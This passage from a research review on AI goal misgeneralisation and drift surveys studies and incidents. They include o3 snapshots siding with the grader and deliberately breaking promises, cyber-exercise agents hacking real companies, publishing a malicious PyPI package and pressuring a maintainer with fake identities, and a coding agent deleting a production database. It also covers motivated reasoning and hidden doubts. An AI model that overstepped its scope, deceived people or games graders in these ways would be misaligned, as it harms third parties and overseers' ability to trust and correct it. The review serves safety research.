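The lemma shows only that training may produce such an agent, not how likely that is, and real training processes favour some equally high-scoring agents over others. The lemma also requires an exact tie in score. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels breaks the tie, because an agent that always runs to the end then loses up to 0.2 points per level on average. That small loss was enough to change the outcome in CoinRun, which no one could have predicted from the lemma.

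Agents can also learn a wrong goal when the right one would earn more reward in training. The mice kept favouring the corner after it had become an unreliable guide to the cheese, and the shield collector ate some apples in training and never earned a point for a shield. Neither agent had learned to play perfectly, which is why a wrong goal that loses little reward in training can survive.

The first step of Friedl and colleagues' proof matters most for the relation between picture and goal. It draws on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent acting optimally under every shift must, in almost all environments of a certain kind, have learned a nearly accurate model of cause and effect. Skill across many situations is therefore evidence that the agent has a good picture, but not that its goal is the intended one, because the theorem takes the goal as given. The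 theorem also assumes that the agent's decision affects only its own utility. This is not true of CoinRun or of most agents' work, but Lemma 1 does not need the assumption.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent acquires when reward leaves several open. They trained 12 small agents, each to find a different object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes that it saw as images. The objects covered every combination of three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young then trained eight copies of each agent on a second target, using a different red or black object for each copy. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis.

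In the tests, each maze contained two objects and the agent could go to either. Adding a new colour and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which made 276 possible pairs, with one test environment for each pair. Every agent played 100 episodes in each environment.

Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two objects, so they might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the rule

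P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An agent with circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) cannot fit this rule. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted an agent's favourite in 89.73% of the held-out pairs on average. This average covers a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Most agents thus acquired something like a consistent ranking of objects they had never had to compare.

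Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses attracted them most strongly, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. Although the agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, the one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent had also preferred colour, by a wide margin. Brown and Young attributed the advantage of shape to the type of image-processing network they used, so it should not be taken as a general rule about what agents learn to pursue.

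Early goals also survived later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. When two successive targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new one. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond mostly made the agent value red more. *Value Drifts* found similar persistence in language models' stances.

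To explain these patterns, Brown and Young introduced a method called latent policy gradients, which simulates training on a handful of numbers instead of a network with 4.8 million parameters. The value of an object is

v = φ · S w

Here φ lists the object's features as ones and zeros, and w holds ten latent variables that change during training. S is a matrix that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. If p is the probability that the agent goes to its target, then p = 1 / (1 + e^−v), and simulated training adjusts w to increase

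J = p + τ × h(p)

The entropy h(p) is largest when p is one half, so the second term, with weight τ, keeps the simulated agent from becoming completely reliable. If the maze has no second object, the adjustment stops when v reaches 1/τ. Each stage of training therefore raises the target's value to a fixed level and changes nothing else in w.

A simplified example shows why this produces the observed effects. Suppose all features gain value equally fast, training on one doesn't affect the others, every value starts at 0, and the fixed level is 1.4, which is close to the fitted one. Training on a red diamond then raises red and diamond to 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4. If the next target is a red cross, red already supplies 0.7, so red and cross gain only 0.35 each.

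| Feature | Red diamond only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.7 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

In the middle column, the old value for diamonds persists, the value for red increases, and the cross gets only half the value it would have had without the earlier training. This agent would lean towards a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its latest stage of training was on crosses.

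The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents. Using only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of the clear-cut pairs. Accuracy fell to 79% when the comparison ignored how often an agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% on the first measure, so the earlier stage clearly mattered. A version given both targets but not their order scored 87.1%, which suggests that order explains little of the overall variation, though it matters in particular cases.

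Brown and Young studied tiny agents with one kind of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training, and they trained each agent only once. Within that setting, they show that a goal can be a predictable product of the whole training history. Developers who look only at the last thing an agent learned would often misjudge what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

### Siding with the grader

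Language models can misgeneralise a goal without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for two unknown values and then evaluated a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?". All ten examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking a question before answering.

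The grader's approval is a proxy with more serious consequences. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. It may learn to report whether the code is correct, or whether the engineer would think it is. Even if every training label is right, the two policies will differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Two proven results apply to this case. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training process that is neutral between equally capable agents may produce one that imitates the grader. If the grader makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then under certain conditions every agent that maximises the training reward imitates the grader.

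This makes the remedy from CoinRun hard to apply. Moving the coin worked because the reward moved with it, so levels that separated the two goals rewarded the intended one. In training on a grader's scores, the reward always matches the grader's judgement. Training examples can separate the two goals only where the grader and the developers disagree, and those examples reward the wrong goal.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this goal in snapshots of OpenAI's o3. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In their experiment on broken promises, the late snapshot's behaviour depended far more on its beliefs about the grader than the early snapshot's did. They found the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences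 unless it falsified regulatory reports.

Most of the study used choices with no moral content, such as whether to build a list in Python with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. As in the promise experiment, two copies of the model learned opposite preferences from invented documents. The measure is

grader gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

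where "rate" is how often the model writes comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences, because when researchers described only one party's preference in preliminary tests, models inferred that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began writing comprehensions to please the leadership.

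Højmark and colleagues made 36 such copies of each of four o3 snapshots, to cover three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whichever party it was set against. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents about preferences in general. The trend was clear in short Python problems and the promise test, but weaker and partly uncertain in longer programming exercises and in coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma.

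To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models with known training histories. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, against 33 in the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15 points, against 2 in the original, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned cheating less thoroughly. The measure did less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

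Some of the late snapshot's reasoning seems to state the wrong goal directly. In one run, it recalled from the documents that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done. It then reasoned that graders usually run the tests, promised not to use the forbidden tool and used it. It wrote, "This is explicit deception". The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it does not show how often the model reasons this way. But in that run the model recalled the developers' preference and acted against it, so a false belief about what they wanted cannot explain its behaviour.

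The evidence comes from one training run, using snapshots without safety training and mostly short tasks. Training on invented documents may also have side effects. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level, probably because both made honesty more prominent. The difference between the two sets is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

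A reward-seeking model can also be wrong about its environment. Højmark and colleagues note that current models are sometimes mistaken about whether a grader is present and what it rewards. Such a model might cut corners in real work because it thinks the work is a graded exercise. Correcting that belief would change its behaviour without changing its goal.

### A wrong goal or a failed skill?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak. All the examples were demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and test, and none had caused harm in the real world. Researchers could observe only a system's behaviour, so they could not know which goal it had learned, if any. Hadshar also argued that a wrong goal is often hard to distinguish from a failed skill. For example, a medical classifier may learn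 that tumours photographed next to a ruler are malignant. Its errors are equally consistent with being good at detecting rulers and being bad at detecting cancer.

Shah and colleagues say a system has learned the wrong goal only if it could also achieve the intended one in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it through the obstacles just as skilfully, although its observations included the penalties it was collecting. Its final score was far below zero and worse than if it had stood still.

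Even so, one can always invent a goal that fits. The agent that got stuck was perfectly successful if its goal was to stay where it was, and Friedl and colleagues' definition, taken literally, does not exclude such goals. Langosco and colleagues deal with this by comparing two explanations of a run τ (here a sequence of states and actions):

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

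The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over fixed rules of behaviour d, with each goal or rule weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. A system counts as having a wrong goal only if the reward is low and the goals fit its behaviour better on average than the fixed rules do. Contrived goals start with little weight, so they contribute little. The result still depends on the starting weights, for which there is no agreed standard.

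Work from 2026 adds better evidence on both of Hadshar's points about interpretation. Brown and Young's agents made largely consistent choices across 276 pairs of objects, which one would not expect if their skills had broken down. The o3 results are stronger evidence because the experimenters changed the model's belief about the grader and kept the task the same. The late snapshot nearly always kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so inability cannot explain why it usually broke the promise when it believed the opposite.

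Researchers can now also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that pushing the model's activity away from this representation changes its behaviour and lowers its reward in training. Such experiments may still identify something looser than a single goal. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions had learned a different proxy from the part that estimated future reward, so even a small agent need not have one goal that explains all its behaviour.

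Hadshar's complaint about demonstrations is somewhat weaker now, because the o3 snapshots came from a company's actual training run rather than a maze built to produce the failure. However, the snapshots were not the released model, and the researchers themselves supplied the conflict between grader and leadership. The documents also stated explicitly what each party wanted, and an agent in ordinary use usually can't count on having that information.

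## Drift as the result of boundaries nobody specified

An agent can have its facts and its goal right and still not know what it is allowed to do, because permission depends on what people have decided, and the information available to the agent may not include those decisions. If nobody has told it the limits of the task, it has to guess them from its circumstances. On this explanation, drift is mainly the fault of the people who set the task, because the agent pursues the goal they gave it but exceeds a limit they had in mind and didn't state.

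The best evidence for this comes from hacking tests that went wrong in 2026. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent is told to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The same attack on a machine outside the exercise would be a crime, so the agent needs to know which machines are included.

### Four exercises that reached the internet

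Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in July, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each run, an agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, although the prompts said there was none, and no prompt stated the scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. The agent went outside the exercise for a different reason each time.

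An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally caused a conflict between two network addresses, which cut off its target and made the exercise unsolvable. The model recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because Anthropic's own software was also misconfigured. It tried seven more times. Unable to finish or stop, it explored its surroundings, found a way onto the internet, broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model reached its token limit.

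During an exercise, an internal research model lost its target because the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, reached the internet and scanned about 9,000 possible targets. It mistook machines near its old target for other competitors' machines and broke into a real company's system. It stopped after recognising the company's name.

Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. This happened in four runs. In the most aggressive one, the model downloaded user records and deleted a user's account.

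Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the internet. A document in the exercise suggested a route to the flag through a software package, so the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it within the hour. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a malicious package was the intended solution but considers it plausible. If so, the model did roughly what the designers had in mind, but on the real repository instead of an imitation.

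In three of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after its route to the flag had closed or failed. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which suggests that several things have to go wrong together. Nobody had specified a scope that ruled out a break-in, but an open connection and usually a blocked task preceded it.

### From "reachable" to "in scope"

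Opus 4.7 shows most clearly how an agent can fill in a boundary nobody specified, because it knew that its target was a real company. It still inferred that the company was part of the exercise, since the name matched and it could reach the company's website from the exercise network.

In a properly sealed exercise, an agent is allowed to attack every system it can reach, so it is always right to infer that a reachable system is in scope. The misconfiguration let the agent reach much of the internet without changing which systems it was allowed to attack. Until then, an agent that attacks whatever it can reach would behave identically to one that attacks only what it is allowed to, much as the two possible goals in CoinRun would have produced the same behaviour until the experimenters moved the coin.

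Because the prompt denied internet access, the model had more reason to infer that any website it could reach belonged to the exercise. The site's realism was weak evidence against this, since designers of such exercises often add realistic details. In July, Anthropic said it was arguably reasonable to believe that the real systems were simulated. Opus 4.7, by contrast, did not think the company was simulated, but the false statement about internet access could also support the idea that the company had agreed to take part.

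The model's answers to questions support this reading. Anthropic restarted the recorded run at various points during the attack and asked about the target. In 89% of answers the model said the company was real, and in 75% it said it was authorised to access the system. When it had to divide its confidence among three possibilities, it gave the following averages:

| What the system might be | Probability |
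|---|---|
| A real company, by arrangement with the organisers | 47% |
| Something built for the exercise | 27% |
| A real company with no connection to the exercise | 25% |

In one answer, the model put the chance that it was authorised at 95%, because it took participation in an exercise with a set target to be authorisation in itself. When Anthropic then asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not.

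Permission also seems to have affected what the model did. When Anthropic edited the record to show that access was forbidden, the model mostly stopped attacking, whereas adding evidence that the company was real made no difference. This is what one would expect if the missing boundary was the main problem.

But the table also counts against Opus 4.7. An agent that puts the chance of attacking an unrelated company at one in four has good reason to check first, even if someone else forgot to specify the scope. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the run, the model's reasoning raised the question of who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of cases. The probabilities are answers to questions the model had not raised itself, so it may never have weighed them during the attack.

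The early version of Opus 4.6 was similar. In its recorded reasoning, it never described its surroundings as simulated or questioned its authorisation, and in 87% of that reasoning it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. It had tried to stop when it knew the task was impossible, so indifference to instructions is an unlikely explanation. It still almost never considered that it might be attacking an unrelated victim.

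### When the internet was open on purpose

Anthropic's incidents combine a missing scope with a false statement about the network, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, involved no such statement. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers gave agents internet access to let them download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

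AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious of these runs, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

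Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. In those runs, as in Anthropic's exercises, the agent faced both an unstated limit and a task that seemed blocked.

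The inference from "reachable" to "in scope" explains much less here. AISI's agents could reach the whole internet by design, and it would be absurd to conclude that the whole internet was a target. Mythos 5 had a different reason for treating people as legitimate targets. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Mythos 5 also went beyond the scope in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so AISI does not regard the faulty prompts as a full explanation.

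The models also differed in how they behaved under the same lack of instructions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 |

This comparison is rough because the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly among the models, and a weaker model may never have got far enough to consider such an attack. Even so, if the missing instruction were all that mattered, Mythos 5 would probably not account for nine of the ten runs.

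### Limits that users leave unsaid

Ordinary requests often leave limits unstated, and people usually respect those limits anyway. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents can do the same. Someone who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space does not want to lose active projects or files with no backup. Someone who asks it to forward an email thread to a new supplier does not want the supplier to read internal comments about pricing.

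The test has 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. The agent receives a short request and descriptions of three to five apps, settings or services that it can inspect and change. A second language model simulates the phone, following a written specification that includes rules the agent can't see. The agent has up to 50 steps and cannot ask the user anything. A third model checks the record against a list of requirements, such as verifying that a backup exists before deleting a file. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement.

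The scenarios fall into four groups: 70 test whether the agent infers an unstated goal, 56 whether it avoids severe and irreversible harm, 46 whether it protects privacy and security, and 33 whether it adapts to a user's disability or other needs. The harm and privacy groups are the most relevant to boundaries. Many of the other scenarios test thoroughness. In one, two people want to share a pair of earphones, and the agent has to notice that each earpiece needs the full sound at the same volume.

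Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ran 16 models. The table gives the share of scenarios that some of them passed.

| Model | All scenarios | Irreversible harm | Privacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 48.2% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 48.2% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 50.0% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 32.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5% | 19.6% | 10.9% |

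The best model overall passed fewer than half of the scenarios, although it met 73% of the individual requirements on average. A larger reasoning budget did not reliably help, changing the pass rate by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points across six models.

These rates do not show how often agents overstep in everyday use, and are better read as evidence about how agents fail. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The models are also nearly a year old or older.

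The agents mostly failed because they did not check their environment. In one scenario, a user wanted old documents archived, and some of the files were marked as pending legal review. Agents could have seen this with a single query, but 68% did not check and archived those files with the rest. Agents that succeeded tended to inspect the situation before they changed anything.

This finding makes it harder to blame the people who set the tasks. The user left each constraint unstated, but the scenarios were built so that an agent could discover it, and the author and two other reviewers checked that people would share the expectation. Some of the drift that seems to come from a missing boundary therefore comes from the agent's incomplete picture of its environment, which it could have filled in before acting.

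### A production database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes without touching live data. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

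To do this, the agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed both the production database and the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. The latest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. Customers were arriving at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

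When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not verified this. A model's later explanation may not give the real cause, but this one fits what the agent did. The agent had a false picture of what its action would affect.

The technical boundary was also much wider than anyone at PocketOS realised. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane emphasised the surrounding systems more than the model's decisions. Railway let a single command erase a volume without confirmation, and its tokens were not limited to one environment or kind of operation.

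However, the boundary was only partly unspecified, because the agent had relevant rules. One prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover it, but the deletion plainly fell within the rule's purpose. The agent acknowledged this afterwards, calling the deletion far worse than the example in the rule. It also admitted that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

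### How much a clearer boundary would have changed

Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is almost certainly true, but it does little to support one explanation of the agents' behaviour over another, because isolation would also have stopped an agent that had a wrong goal or was reckless about harm.

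In its July account, Anthropic judged that Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope. Later evidence makes this doubtful for Mythos 5. Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour, so the rate is probably higher than it would be in a fixed environment. In AISI's follow-up tests, also simulated, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after Järviniemi and colleagues explicitly instructed it not to.

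Mythos 5 also seems to have inferred the boundary during the original incident, though nobody had specified it. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It went ahead after persuading itself that the internet it had reached was simulated. A written scope would have added little to what the model had already worked out, though it might have made the boundary harder to argue away.

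In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It now holds that Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail. AISI (2026) adds a requirement for testers, whose environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The two demands are compatible, since a tester's duty to isolate the network does not excuse an agent that attacks third parties when that isolation fails.

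A list of prohibited actions is never complete. AISI's agents, for example, deceived people in ways AISI had not thought to forbid. A list of permitted systems works better because it excludes every system not on it. An instruction to attack only listed machines would have ruled out every outside system in Anthropic's four incidents, including those nobody had imagined an agent could reach.

A list of permitted machines is harder to write for ordinary work. AISI's agents needed the internet to fetch their tools, so a short list would have prevented them from doing the task properly. Listing the systems an agent may use also doesn't specify what it may do to them. The agent at PocketOS was working in the right environment when it chose a destructive remedy, and the agents that archived files under legal review were handling documents the user had given them to work on. Part of the boundary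 has to come from professional norms, as Cao and colleagues recognise, but an agent that meets a case no instruction covers still has to decide whether to investigate further, ask or go ahead.

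## Drift as commitment to a task distorting the picture

An agent's picture of its surroundings depends partly on what it decides to check and how it interprets what it finds. If its task influences those decisions, its goals can shape its beliefs as well as the reverse. For example, an agent might conclude that its target is simulated because that conclusion lets it continue the task.

Anthropic came to this view gradually. In July 2026, it said its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that this explanation overlooked motivated reasoning. At the end of August, Anthropic listed motivated reasoning among the likely failures, but added that the design of the exercises had contributed. In September, it withdrew the July claim.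 It had based that claim on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning text they write before acting, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, borrow their definition of motivated reasoning from psychology. The reasoner has a desired outcome in mind and works towards it, for example by emphasising the reasons in its favour and playing down the others. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning. An unbiased agent would follow Bayes' rule:

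new odds of "real" = old odds of "real" × P(evidence | real) / P(evidence | simulated)

This rule does not include what the agent stands to gain by acting. If the prospect of that gain still changes the odds the agent assigns, its reasoning is motivated.

### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, using the run in which the model had published a malicious package. It showed each tool output (the text returned after an action) to a separate instance of Mythos 5 without the rest of the record, then compared the resulting judgements with the reasoning in the original run. It did the same for the period in which Anthropic's internal research model, having lost its target, tried to work out whether the internet was real.

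| Model | Real, out of context | Real, during the run | Simulated, during the run | Ambiguous or not discussed, during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% | 38% | 31% |

Mythos 5 clearly labelled evidence as real only three times. In one case, it noted that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet", but by its next action it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners later installed its package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

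The internal research model was more careful, spending about 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) on the question and running tests. One security certificate exactly matched the published one, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. When Anthropic replayed this deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

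The comparison probably overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the separate instances directly whether each output came from a real system, whereas the original run didn't have to consider the question. The separate instances also lacked the rest of the record, including the false statement in the prompt that there was no internet access. An unbiased agent with the full record would have some reason to call more of the outputs simulated, though hardly enough to explain a fall from 79% to 1%.

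### Admissions that faded

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, before it had seen most of the evidence, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this was possible. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package.

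The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not see. This suggests that the model left some of its doubts out of its ordinary answers, although the offer of privacy may also have implied that there was something to confess.

When the model conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. The question made the earlier estimate awkward but contained no new evidence about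 the target, so it should not have changed the estimate.

The internal research model admitted bias more readily. Anthropic told it that it had accepted signs of a simulation too easily and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether this was biased. It admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of them it also reversed its conclusion and said the internet was real. Some of this agreement may have been mere compliance, because the question stated the accusation explicitly.

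### Fifteen bad arguments for one conclusion

AISI found a similar pattern in its own incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of an open-source project. Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models whether the maintainer was real and catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

The most common argument, which appeared in 90% of responses, was that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the organisers because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. But many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant. Another argument was that the project's subject matched the theme of the exercise, but Mythos 5 had found the project by searching for that theme. It also reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part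 of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, which was the point in doubt.

The catalogue's one-sidedness is less striking than it sounds, because the maintainer was a real person and a weak argument for that conclusion would have been easier to overlook. Comparisons between models are more informative. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, which is hard to explain by a general weakness in reasoning.

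Järviniemi and colleagues also followed 25 simulated continuations of the attack and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it spent on the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and the more invalid arguments it gave. Yet when a different model, Opus 5, reviewed only the results of Mythos 5's actions, it found that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in six and supported a link in one.

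### Signs of rationalisation inside the network

Anthropic looked for doubts that Mythos 5 did not express, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The model's reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 actions, but the tool's output indicated that the environment was real at 44 of them. The tool also found stable signs of rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which the model called its actions harmless, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing".

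Anthropic rightly treats these results as weak evidence. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and even a literally correct description may not reveal a hidden motive, because the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing.

A more controlled study supports the general idea that a conclusion can precede the reasoning offered for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They counted a response as motivated if the hint changed the model's answer, and set aside cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe predicted motivated responses about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all the reasoning.

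An answer that the researchers had placed in the model's own earlier turn was the most effective hint, changing more answers than an expert's suggestion did. A model's apparent commitment to an answer may therefore bias its reasoning even when the model has no task to protect.

### The momentum effect

Anthropic found that Mythos 5's own recent actions could outweigh an explicit instruction. Anthropic restarted the model near points where it had acted harmfully and inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often the model stopped, by the number of its own turns that came after the reminder.

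| Model turns after the reminder | Stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. The intervening turns came from the original run, so the edited record showed a model that had already ignored the reminder and carried on. The experiment therefore shows that a record of disobedience makes further disobedience more likely. The figures do not mean that 60% of reminders wear off within three turns, because the model would usually have stopped at once if it had responded directly to the reminder.

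The experiment measured actions rather than beliefs. Anthropic suspects that momentum also affected how the model interpreted evidence, which would be consistent with the steady fall in its admissions. By the time Mythos 5 published its package, its record contained hundreds of actions taken as if the internet were simulated.

### Goal drift over long runs

Earlier experiments suggest that momentum builds with time spent on a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, 2025) told agents in a simulated investment fund to pursue profit at first and then switch to cutting emissions. After the switch, an agent had to buy different shares and sell its old ones. Drift generally increased with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right shares, but after 64 quarters,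 and with messages urging it towards profit, it failed to sell most of the old ones.

Arike and colleagues then tested four possible causes:

1. They replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause.
2. They deleted the agent's history but left its shares in place. Drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase, which ruled out the growing complexity of the portfolio.
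3. They kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. The more of these the record contained, the worse the agent did at its real task.
4. They had GPT-4o mini continue first phases recorded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reverse, to test whether some models drift less because they reason better about their goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less than on its own records and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more, but a large gap between the two remained.

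They conclude that drift comes mainly from agents' tendency to continue patterns in their own record, and less from reasoning about the goal. They consider the third result only suggestive because most of the correlations with drift in the original test were not statistically significant.

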